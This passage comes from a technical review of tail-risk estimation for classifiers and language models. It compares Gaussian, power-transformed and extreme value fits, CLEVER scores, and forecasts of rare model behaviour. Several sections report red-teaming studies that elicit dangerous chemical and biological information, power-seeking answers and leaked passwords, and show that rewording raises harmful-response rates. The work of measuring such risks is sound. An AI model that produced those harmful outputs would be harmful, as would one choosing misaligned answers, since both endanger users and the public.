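exceedances. For ξ near zero, that is about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1 and about 6,280 for a difference of 0.05. Zhou treats this as a minimum, because the conditions above are stricter than the standard test behind the formula.

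Zhou's pilot had too few exceedances to compare ξ reliably between conditions. Zhou gave Qwen 2,000 prompts and added random noise to the input token embeddings. The fitted ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with moderate noise, and the GPD passed the Anderson-Darling test in every condition. With only 100 exceedances per condition, however, the difference was barely larger than its standard error of about 0.26. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916.

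Larger samples did not make ξ stable across thresholds. Zhou refitted each model on the logit scale at thresholds from 70% to 98.5%, and the standard deviation of ξ across these fits was between 0.11 and 0.19. At the 97% threshold, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met every condition except stability, and their ξ values differed by 0.139. No pair met those conditions at 95%, 96%, 98% or 99%. Someone who had looked only at the 97% threshold could have reported the difference in tail shape as real.

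Instability of this size would make an estimated failure rate useless. In the running example of 10,000 shortfalls, lowering ξ by only 0.09 reduced the estimate to zero.

In the final comparison, at 99% on the logit scale, none of the six pairs of models met all the conditions. In five pairs, the averages were not close enough. The sixth pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, differed in ξ by 0.095, just short of the required 0.1. This is weak evidence that their tails are alike, because in Zhou's simulations with GPD data the rules detected a true difference of exactly 0.1 only about 46% of the time, however many exceedances there were. The comparison also used 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 the protocol requires.

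Zhou then scored the same continuations by the average negative log-probability that Qwen2.5-3B assigned to each token. This score has no upper cap and is high when Qwen assigns the text a low probability. The GPD failed for every model at the 95%, 97% and 99% thresholds, and the fitted ξ at 95% ranged from −0.35 to 0.13. Many of the highest-scoring outputs were different kinds of text from the rest, including stray code and leftover template text. This is the problem of mixed populations that Haxholli and Lorenzi describe, and changing the scale can't fix it. Zhou suggests using a score that targets one kind of content, or fitting a mixture of tails.

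Zhou's study covers four models, one set of prompts and two kinds of score, and Zhou does not claim that POT is unsuitable for language models or that logits are the best scale. The protocol has never accepted a genuine difference in real data, so it has been shown only to reject false ones.

The original plan specified the probability scale and the 95% threshold, and Zhou changed both after seeing the fits. The changes made a positive finding less likely in this case, but Zhou warns that the same reasonable-looking steps could produce a false positive elsewhere. A tester estimating a failure rate could also choose the scale and threshold after seeing the fits, and each combination would give a different rate.

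### Heavier tails than normal in 36 networks

Zhou's scores come from judging finished text. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, measured scores closer to margins, in 36 pretrained networks for images, sound and language. For each input, they took the network's internal representation, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. They averaged the representations within each class to get its centroid, and scored an input for a class by projecting its representation onto the direction of that centroid. They assigned each input to the class with the highest score.

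An error occurs when the score for a rival class is unusually high, so errors depend on the upper tail of the rival scores. Avidan and colleagues standardised these scores and found that the density of the upper tail is close to

p(s) ∝ (a² + s²)^(−ν/2),

which is a rescaled Student's t distribution. A smaller ν means a heavier tail, and the normal distribution is the limit as ν grows. Because ν describes the density, the tail probability falls like s^(−(ν − 1)), and the corresponding GPD shape is ξ = 1/(ν − 1).

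The fitted ν ranged from 3.7 to 21.9, which corresponds to ξ between 0.37 and 0.05. The table gives examples from two families, the DINOv3 image networks and the Qwen3 language models.

| Network | Parameters | ν | Implied ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DINOv3 | 21 million | 19.3 | 0.05 |
| Largest DINOv3 | 7 billion | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| Smallest Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 21.9 | 0.05 |
| Largest Qwen3, layer 61 | 32 billion | 11.4 | 0.10 |
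| Largest Qwen3, final layer (64) | 32 billion | 98.5 | 0.01 |

Avidan and colleagues derived a formula for each network's accuracy by assuming that the scores are normally distributed. The formula overestimated accuracy by about six percentage points on average, predicting 73.4% when the true figure was 67.2%. It therefore predicted almost a fifth fewer errors than occurred.

These errors are common, and the discrepancy should be larger for rarer ones. If ν = 11, which is typical of the language models, the probability of a score more than five standard deviations above the mean is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ under the Student distribution and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ under the normal distribution, which is about 400 times smaller. This assumes that the Student distribution still fits that far into the tail.

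Avidan and colleagues corrected their formula by widening the normal distribution by a single factor for each network, chosen to match the observed accuracies. The factor averaged 1.16 and brought the predicted average accuracy within one percentage point of the true value. This correction may not work for rare errors. Widening a normal distribution by 12%, about the factor for the largest Qwen3 model, raises the five-standard-deviation probability to 4 × 10⁻⁶, still almost 30 times smaller than the Student figure.

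The scores in this study come from the centroid method, not from the networks' own logits. Avidan and colleagues compared this method with a linear classifier trained on the same representations, which was more accurate by about five percentage points for images and twelve for language models that fill in masked words. For language models that predict the next word, Avidan and colleagues used the layer where the centroid method worked best, usually one to three layers before the last.

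The last two rows of the table show that the tail's shape depends on the layer. In the largest Qwen3 model, the tail at layer 61 was clearly heavier than that of a normal distribution, but at the final layer, from which the model computes its logits, it was almost exactly normal. Within both families, tails also got heavier as networks got larger. A tail shape measured in a small model, or at a convenient layer, therefore may not apply to the logits of a large model.

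### Scores with an upper limit

A power-law tail cannot continue indefinitely in an image network. Pixel values have a fixed range and standard networks are continuous functions of their inputs, so each logit is bounded. The shortfall therefore has a finite endpoint, and its limiting ξ cannot be positive, even if a fit to ordinary data gives a positive estimate.

Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, build this constraint into their estimator. They study networks that approximate a known but slow calculation, and their score is the absolute difference between the network's output and the exact answer. This error is bounded for the same reason as the shortfall, but they point out that maximum likelihood often gives a positive ξ.

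Their method first estimates the endpoint x*. It starts from the largest observed error and adds the gap between the threshold u and a weighted average of the k observations from the threshold downwards. The shape estimate is then

ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(1 − (εᵢ − u)/(x* − u)),

where the sum is over the k largest errors εᵢ. Each logarithm is negative, so ξ must be negative too.

Junike and Oesting tested the method on a network that prices American put options, contracts that let the holder sell a stock at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each and fitted the 270 largest errors in each set, which put the threshold at about a third of a cent. The estimated probability of an error above this threshold was 0.26%, and the true figure, calculated from all the sets together, was 0.25%. The estimates were accurate for probabilities down to 0.01%,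 but unreliable below that because the endpoint was too uncertain.

At a probability of 0.01%, a test set of 100,000 contains about ten such errors, so counting them would estimate the probability with a relative error of about 32%. The method was therefore reliable only where counting was possible. Junike and Oesting also tried Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of an error above x by the average mth power of the errors divided by x^m. This bound holds for a tail of any shape if the average is exact, but it was far above the true probabilities.

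The worst of the 10,000 shortfalls from the earlier sections was −1.58. With a threshold at the top 1%, the endpoint formula adds about 0.13 to this, so the estimated endpoint is −1.45. That is well below zero, so the estimated failure rate is exactly zero, whereas the Gaussian estimate from the same data is positive. An endpoint estimated this way is never far beyond the largest observation, so the method can't predict failures unless the sample already comes close to one.

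Knowing the true limiting shape wouldn't help much either, because a tail may take that shape only at probabilities far below any that matter, as happened with the linear margin under uniform noise. A fitted ξ therefore describes the tail's shape only over the range that the tester sampled.

### CLEVER: estimating a worst case

Extreme value theory can also be used just to estimate an endpoint. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use it to estimate how much an attacker would have to change a picture to make a network misclassify it, and they call this estimate a CLEVER score.

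The score relies on the gradient of the margin, which describes how the margin responds to a small change in each pixel. Its length is the fastest rate at which the margin can change with distance. If the length never exceeds L near the picture, a margin of g cannot drop to zero within a distance of g/L. The clean stop sign from the first section had a margin of 1.5 over "yield". If L is 3, no change shorter than 0.5 can make the network classify it as "yield". If the true L is 6, the safe distance is only 0.25, so underestimating L makes the network look safer than it is.

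The largest gradient is hard to find directly, so CLEVER estimates it from random samples.

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the picture, compute the length of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This is the limiting distribution for maxima of a quantity with a finite endpoint.
4. Use the fitted endpoint as L. The score is g/L, or 5 if that is smaller.

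A CLEVER score is a distance and can't be converted into a failure rate. If the margin is linear and a picture has 3,072 pixel values, a change in a random direction typically moves the margin only about 1/55 as much as the worst change of the same length. A picture can therefore have a low score and still almost never fail under random noise.

Weng and colleagues checked the reverse Weibull fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions, and the fit passed for nearly all pictures. But a good fit to the 500 maxima doesn't show that the endpoint is right, because the steepest gradients may lie in a region so small that the random points miss it.

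A comparison with real attacks is more informative. If an attack finds a misclassified picture at some distance, the smallest such distance can be no greater, so any CLEVER score above that distance is wrong as a lower bound. Weng and colleagues compared scores with a strong attack on three large image networks, using 100 pictures. With straight-line distance, the score was too high for at most 4% of the pictures on MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. They describe the gaps on Inception-v3 as fairly small. The true share of wrong scores could be higher, since a better attack might have found shorter distances.

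Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gives a counterexample. It rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before passing it to a network that is easy to fool. The rounding hardly changes the network's answers, but it makes the output constant almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points almost always land where the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which can be so narrow that the samples almost certainly miss it.

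Goodfellow adds that similar failures can happen by accident. When a unit inside a network saturates, numerical rounding can make its gradient exactly zero. CLEVER cannot detect this, so a good score may mean either that the network is robust or that the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the saturation of the softmax function. They also intend it for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can leave the staircase out of the gradient computation and use the gradient of the network that follows it.

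They tried this on DenseNet with two kinds of input processing that hide gradients. The table's scores are averages over up to 100 images, for three choices of wrong class.

| Input processing | Most likely wrong class | Random wrong class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Rounding colours to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
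| Distance found by an attack on the network | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The processing did not raise the scores, so the remedy works in these two cases. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about a staircase can remove it. The reply doesn't address hidden gradients that the designer doesn't know about, and the estimated endpoint is still not guaranteed. The errors on Inception-v3 occurred without any staircase.

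## Extreme value forecasts tested on classifiers and language models

One way to test a fitted tail is to fit it to a small sample, forecast what a larger sample from the same population will contain, and compare the forecast with that larger sample. The difficulty of the test depends on the depth of extrapolation, which is the smallest rate checked multiplied by the size of the fitted sample. A depth of 1 means the fitted sample would contain about one such event on average, and a depth of 1/100 means the event is a hundred times rarer. In Bai and colleagues' experiments with averages of normal numbers, POT worked at a depth of about 1 and failed at about 1/8,000.

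### A straight line through the ten worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a few hundred queries to forecast how a language model will respond to tens of thousands. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million looks harmless to a tester who samples one response. But if the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, the tester can compute the probability without sampling any responses, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token of that sentence.

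The forecast concerns how this probability p varies between queries. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p and has no upper limit. They assume that the highest of many scores follows a Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for maxima when ξ = 0. A Gumbel variable exceeds x with probability 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, the whole expression is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, taking logarithms gives a straight line,

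ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

Jones and colleagues argue that the line also holds for other score distributions whose maxima converge to a Gumbel distribution, but this is only true locally. The normal distribution is one example, and as we saw, an exponential tail (a straight line here) fitted to normal scores is too high further out.

The forecasting method ranks the evaluation queries by score, fits the line to the ten highest by least squares, and extends it to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹⁰ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁸. The size of the exponent falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8, as the queries become ten times rarer. The fitted line extends this pattern to each further tenfold increase in rarity, so the forecast is 10⁻⁶·⁴ for one query in 10,000 and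 10⁻⁵·¹ for one in 100,000.

This is closely related to POT. If we rewrite the line in terms of p, the share of queries with −ln p below t is proportional to t^|a|. That is a GPD for ln p with ξ = −1/|a| (about −0.1 in the example) and its endpoint fixed at p = 1. The endpoint is known here because no probability can exceed 1, whereas Junike and Oesting had to estimate theirs. Knowing it makes it possible to fit a tail to only ten observations. The slope still has a relative error of roughly a third. In the example, an error of that size moves the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 10⁻⁵·¹ to about 10⁻⁴·¹ or 10⁻⁵·⁷.

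Fixing the endpoint at 1 also assumes that some queries, however rare, would produce the behaviour almost every time. If no query in the population produces it more than 1% of the time, the line will eventually overshoot.

### The comparison with a log-normal fit

Jones and colleagues compare the line with a log-normal fit, which assumes that −ln p is lognormal and is therefore a power-transformed fit with λ fixed at 0. Both methods use the score ψ, so this directly compares an extreme value method with a transformed Gaussian one. The line uses only the ten highest scores, while the log-normal fit uses the mean and standard deviation of all of them. They did not try also estimating λ from the data, which might have done better.

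For the main experiments, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted both curves to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and checked the curves on 10,000 to 90,000 others, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. In other experiments, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and measured how likely each prompt made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question.

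The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten in either direction.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous substances** | | |
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.29 | 2.52 |
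| **Misaligned answers** | | |
| Highest probability, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Highest probability, ten questions combined | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Share of prompts above a probability of 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line fit did best in every row. The log-normal fit did better in only a few other comparisons. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 in deployment, its error for the highest probability was 2.10, compared with 2.15 for the line. It also did better on the combined questions when Jones and colleagues measured error as the difference between probabilities instead of their ratio (0.056 against 0.073).

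The log-normal fit also erred more often in the more dangerous direction, underestimating the highest elicitation probability for dangerous substances in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the linear fit.

The two methods differ most in forecasting the share of queries above a set probability, which is the closest of these quantities to a failure rate. The line's error of 0.80 is a factor of about 6, while the log-normal error of 3.66 is a factor of about 4,500. When Jones and colleagues averaged each method's forecasts over 1,000 randomly chosen evaluation sets, the line's error fell from 0.80 to 0.38, but the log-normal error fell only from 3.66 to 3.45. Averaging removes random scatter but not bias, so the line's errors came largely from having only ten points, while the log-normal errors came from having the wrong curve. The log-normal error also rose with more data, from 3.31 at 100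 queries to 4.04 at 1,000.

An error of 0.80 is less impressive than it looks, because the true shares could only fall within a limited range. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when the true share was below one over the number of evaluation queries. The smallest share they could measure was about 1 in 100,000, since they had 100,000 queries per substance. With 1,000 evaluation queries, every true share lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Someone who always guessed 1 in 10,000 would never be wrong by more than one order of magnitude, and would be wrong by about half an order on average if the shares were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The line's average error in this case was 0.76. A real tester couldn't make this guess confidently, because she wouldn't know the lower limit. Still, the test can't show that the line predicts which failures are rarer than others.

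The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability have no such limits. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of them were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least about 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500.

The greatest depth in these tests was 1/900 for forecasts from 100 queries to 90,000, and 1/90 for forecasts from 1,000 queries. The evidence at these depths is thin, because 100,000 queries provide only one deployment set of 50,000 or more for each substance and model. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response reached a depth of 1/500, but Jones and colleagues obtained the 500,000 deployment queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000.

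They also ran a smaller test in which any response containing a key piece of information counted as harmful. No formula gives the probability of such a response directly, so they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The log-normal fit did not work because too many queries produced no harmful responses. The line's error for the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the evaluation set would remain the highest. The greatest depth in this test was 1/100.

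The final experiment used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should buy many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The goal was to find the single most effective query. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

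### Why the line goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error of this forecast into parts, one of which is noise from the ranks of the fitted scores. Apart from its scale, this noise behaves the same way for every model. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. Its true rarity varies from sample to sample, and the average of its logarithm corresponds to about one in 1,780. For the tenth highest score, the discrepancy is only about 5%. The top of the fitted line is therefore too high relative to the bottom, so the line is too steep and the forecasts are too high on average. This bias probably explains part of the overestimation that Jones and colleagues observed, which grew with the distance of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum show that assigning slightly different rarities to the ranked scores can remove the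 bias, but not the random scatter.

The tail's curvature also contributes to the error. The line overestimates the worst score if the tail is lighter than exponential on the ψ scale and underestimates it if the tail is heavier.

The remaining problem is the mixed population that Haxholli and Lorenzi describe. Suppose the model handles one query in 5,000 very badly. An evaluation set of 250 will probably contain no such query, but a deployment of 50,000 will contain about ten, whose scores could lie far above the line.

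Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The line underestimated the highest deployment score for all eleven language models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had mostly seen overestimates. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so their queries were more alike than prompts from many different users.

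In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because its error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and checked it on 2,050 others, only about eight times as many. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60, so even a short extrapolation can fail badly.

### Training a model to be forecastable

A better forecasting method can't fix this if the common inputs contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that the existing method works on it. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small fit set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the first, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the line's errors on the second. A model could also become predictable by getting worse on ordinary inputs, so they apply an adjustment for an input only when it would lower that input's risk score.

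The new method was tested on a language model instructed never to reveal a password, and on an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid while avoiding rare traps. For the password model, training with this method reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model only to reduce its risk lowered the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model. The new method also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for lower risk did.

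For the grid agent, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to do its task well reduced it by a similar factor. The two methods differed clearly only when Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, which raised the factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

The gains on the toxic prompts were smaller. For these prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible. In the example above, the forecast after training was within a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude) of the true value. Across 40 sets of new prompts, training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3, so the typical error was still more than half its original size.

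The deployment sets can expose rare kinds of input only if the training inputs already include them. A developer who has collected examples of a rare failure can use the method to make the model's behaviour on them more predictable. The method does not help with kinds of failure missing from the training data, and an accurate forecast on the familiar kinds might even make her overconfident.

### Forecasting the risk of reworded requests

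Jones and colleagues relied mainly on the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimate the probability that a response to a query is harmful, as judged by a separate model. To avoid sampling huge numbers of harmless responses, they sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reweight the results to match the original model (a form of importance sampling).

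Their measurements show why a single response per query is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 responses to each.

Small changes in wording also changed the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower figure is far too small to confirm by direct sampling, but the increase is large enough to show that one wording can't represent a whole topic.

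They then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimate F from the evaluation queries and compare the resulting forecast with the deployment queries at several values of τ. They call the approximation reliable.

This is a mild test of extrapolation. The evaluation set contained about 2,300 queries and the deployment set about 5,400, so the depth was only about 0.43. If a single evaluation query exceeds τ, counting alone gives a 90% chance that some deployment query will too. A fitted tail matters only for risks above the highest one in the evaluation set.

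The new queries were also similar to the old ones. Angell and colleagues describe a random split of all the paraphrases, and with 25 per request, nearly every request would then have some in each set. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests. To test forecasts for new topics, they would need to keep all the paraphrases of a request in the same set.

### Moving a cut-off beyond the worst positive

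The language model studies forecast how bad the worst case will be. Gruffaz and colleagues instead choose a classifier's cut-off so that a given kind of error becomes very rare. In cancer screening, for example, they want to spare healthy patients a biopsy while missing almost none of the people with cancer, who are the positives. Suppose high scores indicate health and the classifier clears everyone above the cut-off.

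The simplest rule sets the cut-off at the highest score of any positive in the training data. With N positives, a new positive has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring above the cut-off and being missed. Gruffaz and colleagues set the cut-off higher to miss fewer positives.

1. Compare the highest scores of the positives and negatives. If the highest negative score is not significantly higher, clear nobody.
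2. Take the √N highest positive scores and test whether their tail has ξ = 0 or ξ < 0.
3. If ξ = 0, compute the mean excess β̂ of these scores over the next one down, and move the cut-off −β̂ ln(1 − Q) beyond the highest positive, where Q is a chosen confidence level.
4. If ξ < 0, estimate the endpoint and put the cut-off there.

With Q = 0.95, step 3 adds about 3β̂. If the tail is exactly exponential and β̂ is correct, this divides the miss rate by 20, so the classifier should miss about one positive in 20N.

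Gruffaz and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that, with high probability, the miss rate shrinks faster than 1/N as N grows. They assume that ξ is zero or negative, that the tail converges quickly to the GPD (which is not true of lognormal scores), and that the added distance is large enough with a stated confidence. The bound includes a constant, about 22 if the tester allows a 5% chance of error from the choice of threshold, and an unknown function of N that depends on how fast the tail converges. Because that function is unknown, the theorem gives no number for a particular dataset. They present it mainly as motivation for the algorithm.

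In simulations with exponential or nearly exponential scores, where the true miss rates can be calculated, the rule met a target of 1/(N ln N) for N = 25, 100 and 500 when Q was at least 0.9. These targets correspond to depths of about 1/3 to 1/6, and the simulated scores had the tail shape that suits the method best.

They also tested the rule on four real datasets. Corruption describes Brazilian public employees, Credit contains card transactions, and the other two come from cervical cancer screening and an unnamed cancer screening trial, which they call ScreenX. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset. The table shows averages per test fold for the simple rule and for the version that sets a separate cut-off for each feature at Q = 0.95.

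| Dataset | Positives missed, simple rule | Positives missed, Q = 0.95 | Negatives cleared, simple rule | Negatives cleared, Q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1,744 | 860 |
| Credit | 6.7 | 0.6 | 43,402 | 4,929 |
| Cervical | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| ScreenX | 1.6 | 0.3 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

Moving the cut-offs clearly reduced the number of missed positives on three datasets, but it also reduced the number of cleared negatives. The largest drop was on Credit, where cleared negatives fell from about 76% of the total to 9%. On the cervical data, the simple rule was slightly better on both measures.

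These results don't establish a miss rate below 1/N. Credit has 492 positives, which leaves about 394 for training and 98 for each test. Missing 0.6 of 98 is a rate of 0.6%, more than twice the target of 1/394, or 0.25%. One reason is that each feature has its own cut-offs and the classifier clears an item that crosses any of them, so the misses add up. Gruffaz and colleagues chose not to correct for this because it would make the method too cautious when features are correlated. A version that applied the rule to a single combined score missed 0.2 per test, or 0.2%, just below the target.

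On Corruption, the single-score version at Q = 0.95 missed no positives in any of the ten repetitions. But the repetitions reused the same 428 positives, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/428, or 0.7%, which is above the target of 1/342, or 0.29%. ScreenX has only 117 patients, so even if all of them were positive and none were missed, the bound would be 2.6%.

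More repetitions wouldn't solve the problem. Confirming a miss rate of 1/N with 95% confidence takes about 3N new positives without a miss, and confirming the target rate of 1/(20N) at Q = 0.95 takes about 60N. For Corruption, 60N is more than 20,000 positives. Five-fold testing provides only 1.25 test positives for every training positive, so the depth on all four real datasets was 0.8.

### A Gaussian fit with confidence limits

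None of the forecasts so far turns the uncertainty of the fit into an upper bound on a particular classifier's failure rate. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) does this for a Gaussian fit. Failure on demand is an engineering term for the probability that a component fails when a system calls on it. The paper's classifier assigns an input to class 1 if the input's score is positive, so the score acts as a margin for inputs that belong to class 1.

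They compute the mean and standard deviation of the N scores, then replace the mean with a lower confidence limit and the standard deviation with an upper one. If these limits fail with probabilities γ and η, the bound is

Q(z*)(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γ + η − γη,

where Q is the normal tail and z* is the cautious mean divided by the cautious standard deviation. The last three terms cover the chance that at least one limit is wrong, in which case they assume that the classifier always fails. Smaller values of γ and η reduce these terms but push the limits further out, so Günther and Liggesmeyer search for the pair that gives the lowest bound.

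Suppose the scores are normal and the true failure rate is one in a million. With 1,000 trials, a typical sample would give a bound of about 2 in 100,000. That is 20 times the true rate, but about 150 times tighter than the rule of three.

Günther and Liggesmeyer acknowledge that the bound is not mathematically guaranteed, because one step replaces an expected value with the observed sample's value. Choosing γ and η after seeing the data weakens the guarantee further. So they checked the bound on simulated normal scores with samples of 100 to 300, and the bound fell below the true failure rate in about six cases in a million. But the simulation drew the means and standard deviations from the same range, so the true failure rate was above 16% in nearly half the combinations.

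The simulated scores were also exactly normal, and the confidence limits account only for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation. For the earlier bent function, 10,000 trials would typically give a bound below 10⁻¹², but the true failure rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Günther and Liggesmeyer also applied the method to a linear classifier on a public breast cancer dataset. The scores of the malignant cases passed a normality test, but those of the benign cases did not, so the bound's normality assumption held up for only one of the two kinds of error. The classifier made 11 errors on about 340 test cases, an overall error rate of about 3%, which could be checked without extrapolation.

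## The three fits compared, and what makes a tail probability valid

Günther and Liggesmeyer's bound depends on the scores being normal, and every other forecast so far also assumes something about the tail. The effect of these assumptions is easiest to see when all three fits use the same scores. No published study appears to do this with a network's margins and known failure rates. Wu and Hilton tested the Gaussian fit, Levy and colleagues the power-transformed fit, and Bai and colleagues POT, on different problems and at different rates. The comparison below therefore uses distributions whose tails we can calculate.

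### Four tails with known answers

In each row of the table, one in a million scores exceeds the failure level. Each estimate is the value its method approaches as the sample grows without limit, so it contains no sampling error. POT uses the top 1% of the scores.

| Scores | Gaussian fit | Power-transformed fit | POT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exponential | 7 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
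| Lognormal (logarithms have a standard deviation of 1) | 10⁻⁶¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pareto, α = 3 | below 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |

The Gaussian fit severely underestimates the failure rate when the real tail is heavier than a normal one. Exponential scores with a mean of 1 also have a standard deviation of 1, and one in a million of them exceeds 13.8. That is 12.8 standard deviations above the mean, where the Gaussian fit gives a probability of 7 × 10⁻³⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶. For the lognormal and Pareto scores, the failure level is even further above the mean, and the estimate is practically zero.

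The power-transformed fit is right for lognormal scores, whose logarithms are normal, and for normal scores that lie well above zero, which need no transform. For exponential scores, the fitted λ of about 0.265 gives too heavy a tail, so the estimate is about 20 times too high. At a true rate of 10⁻⁹, the estimate would be more than 300 times too high.

For Pareto scores, maximum likelihood gives λ = −α/√2, or −2.1 here. The transformed scores then cannot exceed 0.47, which is 2.2 standard deviations above their mean. A normal distribution has 1.4% of its probability beyond that point, so the estimate never falls below 1.4%, however high the failure level is. Truncating the normal distribution at 0.47 lowers the estimate to 8 × 10⁻⁶.

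POT is exact for the exponential and Pareto scores because their tails are GPDs above any threshold. Normal and lognormal tails both approach ξ = 0 very slowly. For the top 1% of scores, the best-fitting ξ is about −0.09 for normal scores and 0.22 for lognormal ones, so the estimates err in opposite directions. These errors grow further into the tail, as the normal example at about 10⁻¹⁰ showed.

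POT's largest error in the table is a factor of two, but only because the table assumes unlimited data. With 10,000 trials and an exponential tail, its random error is a factor of about 30, whereas the Gaussian fit to 10,000 normal scores has a standard error of about 17%. A tester with a small sample therefore has to choose between a method whose estimates vary widely and one whose estimates vary little but may be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

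### A group that the sample misses

Suppose a network's shortfalls on ordinary road signs are normally distributed, with a failure rate of one in a million. One sign in 10,000 has a reflective sticker, and the network misreads half of these. The true failure rate is then 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times the rate for ordinary signs.

A sample of 1,000 signs has a 90% chance of containing none with stickers, much as RoMA's normality test can miss rare noisy copies. From a sample without stickers, the Gaussian and power-transformed fits will typically give a failure rate of about one in a million, and POT about half that. These estimates would be the same whether the network misread every stickered sign or none, because the sample's margins carry no information about stickered signs.

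More data would not correct the Gaussian fit. If the shortfalls of stickered signs have the same spread as the others but are centred on zero, including them raises the overall standard deviation by only 0.1%, and the estimated failure rate is 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ even with unlimited data. POT can detect the stickered signs once the exceedances include many of them, but half of those signs are failures, which the tester could count directly.

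### A limit on every method

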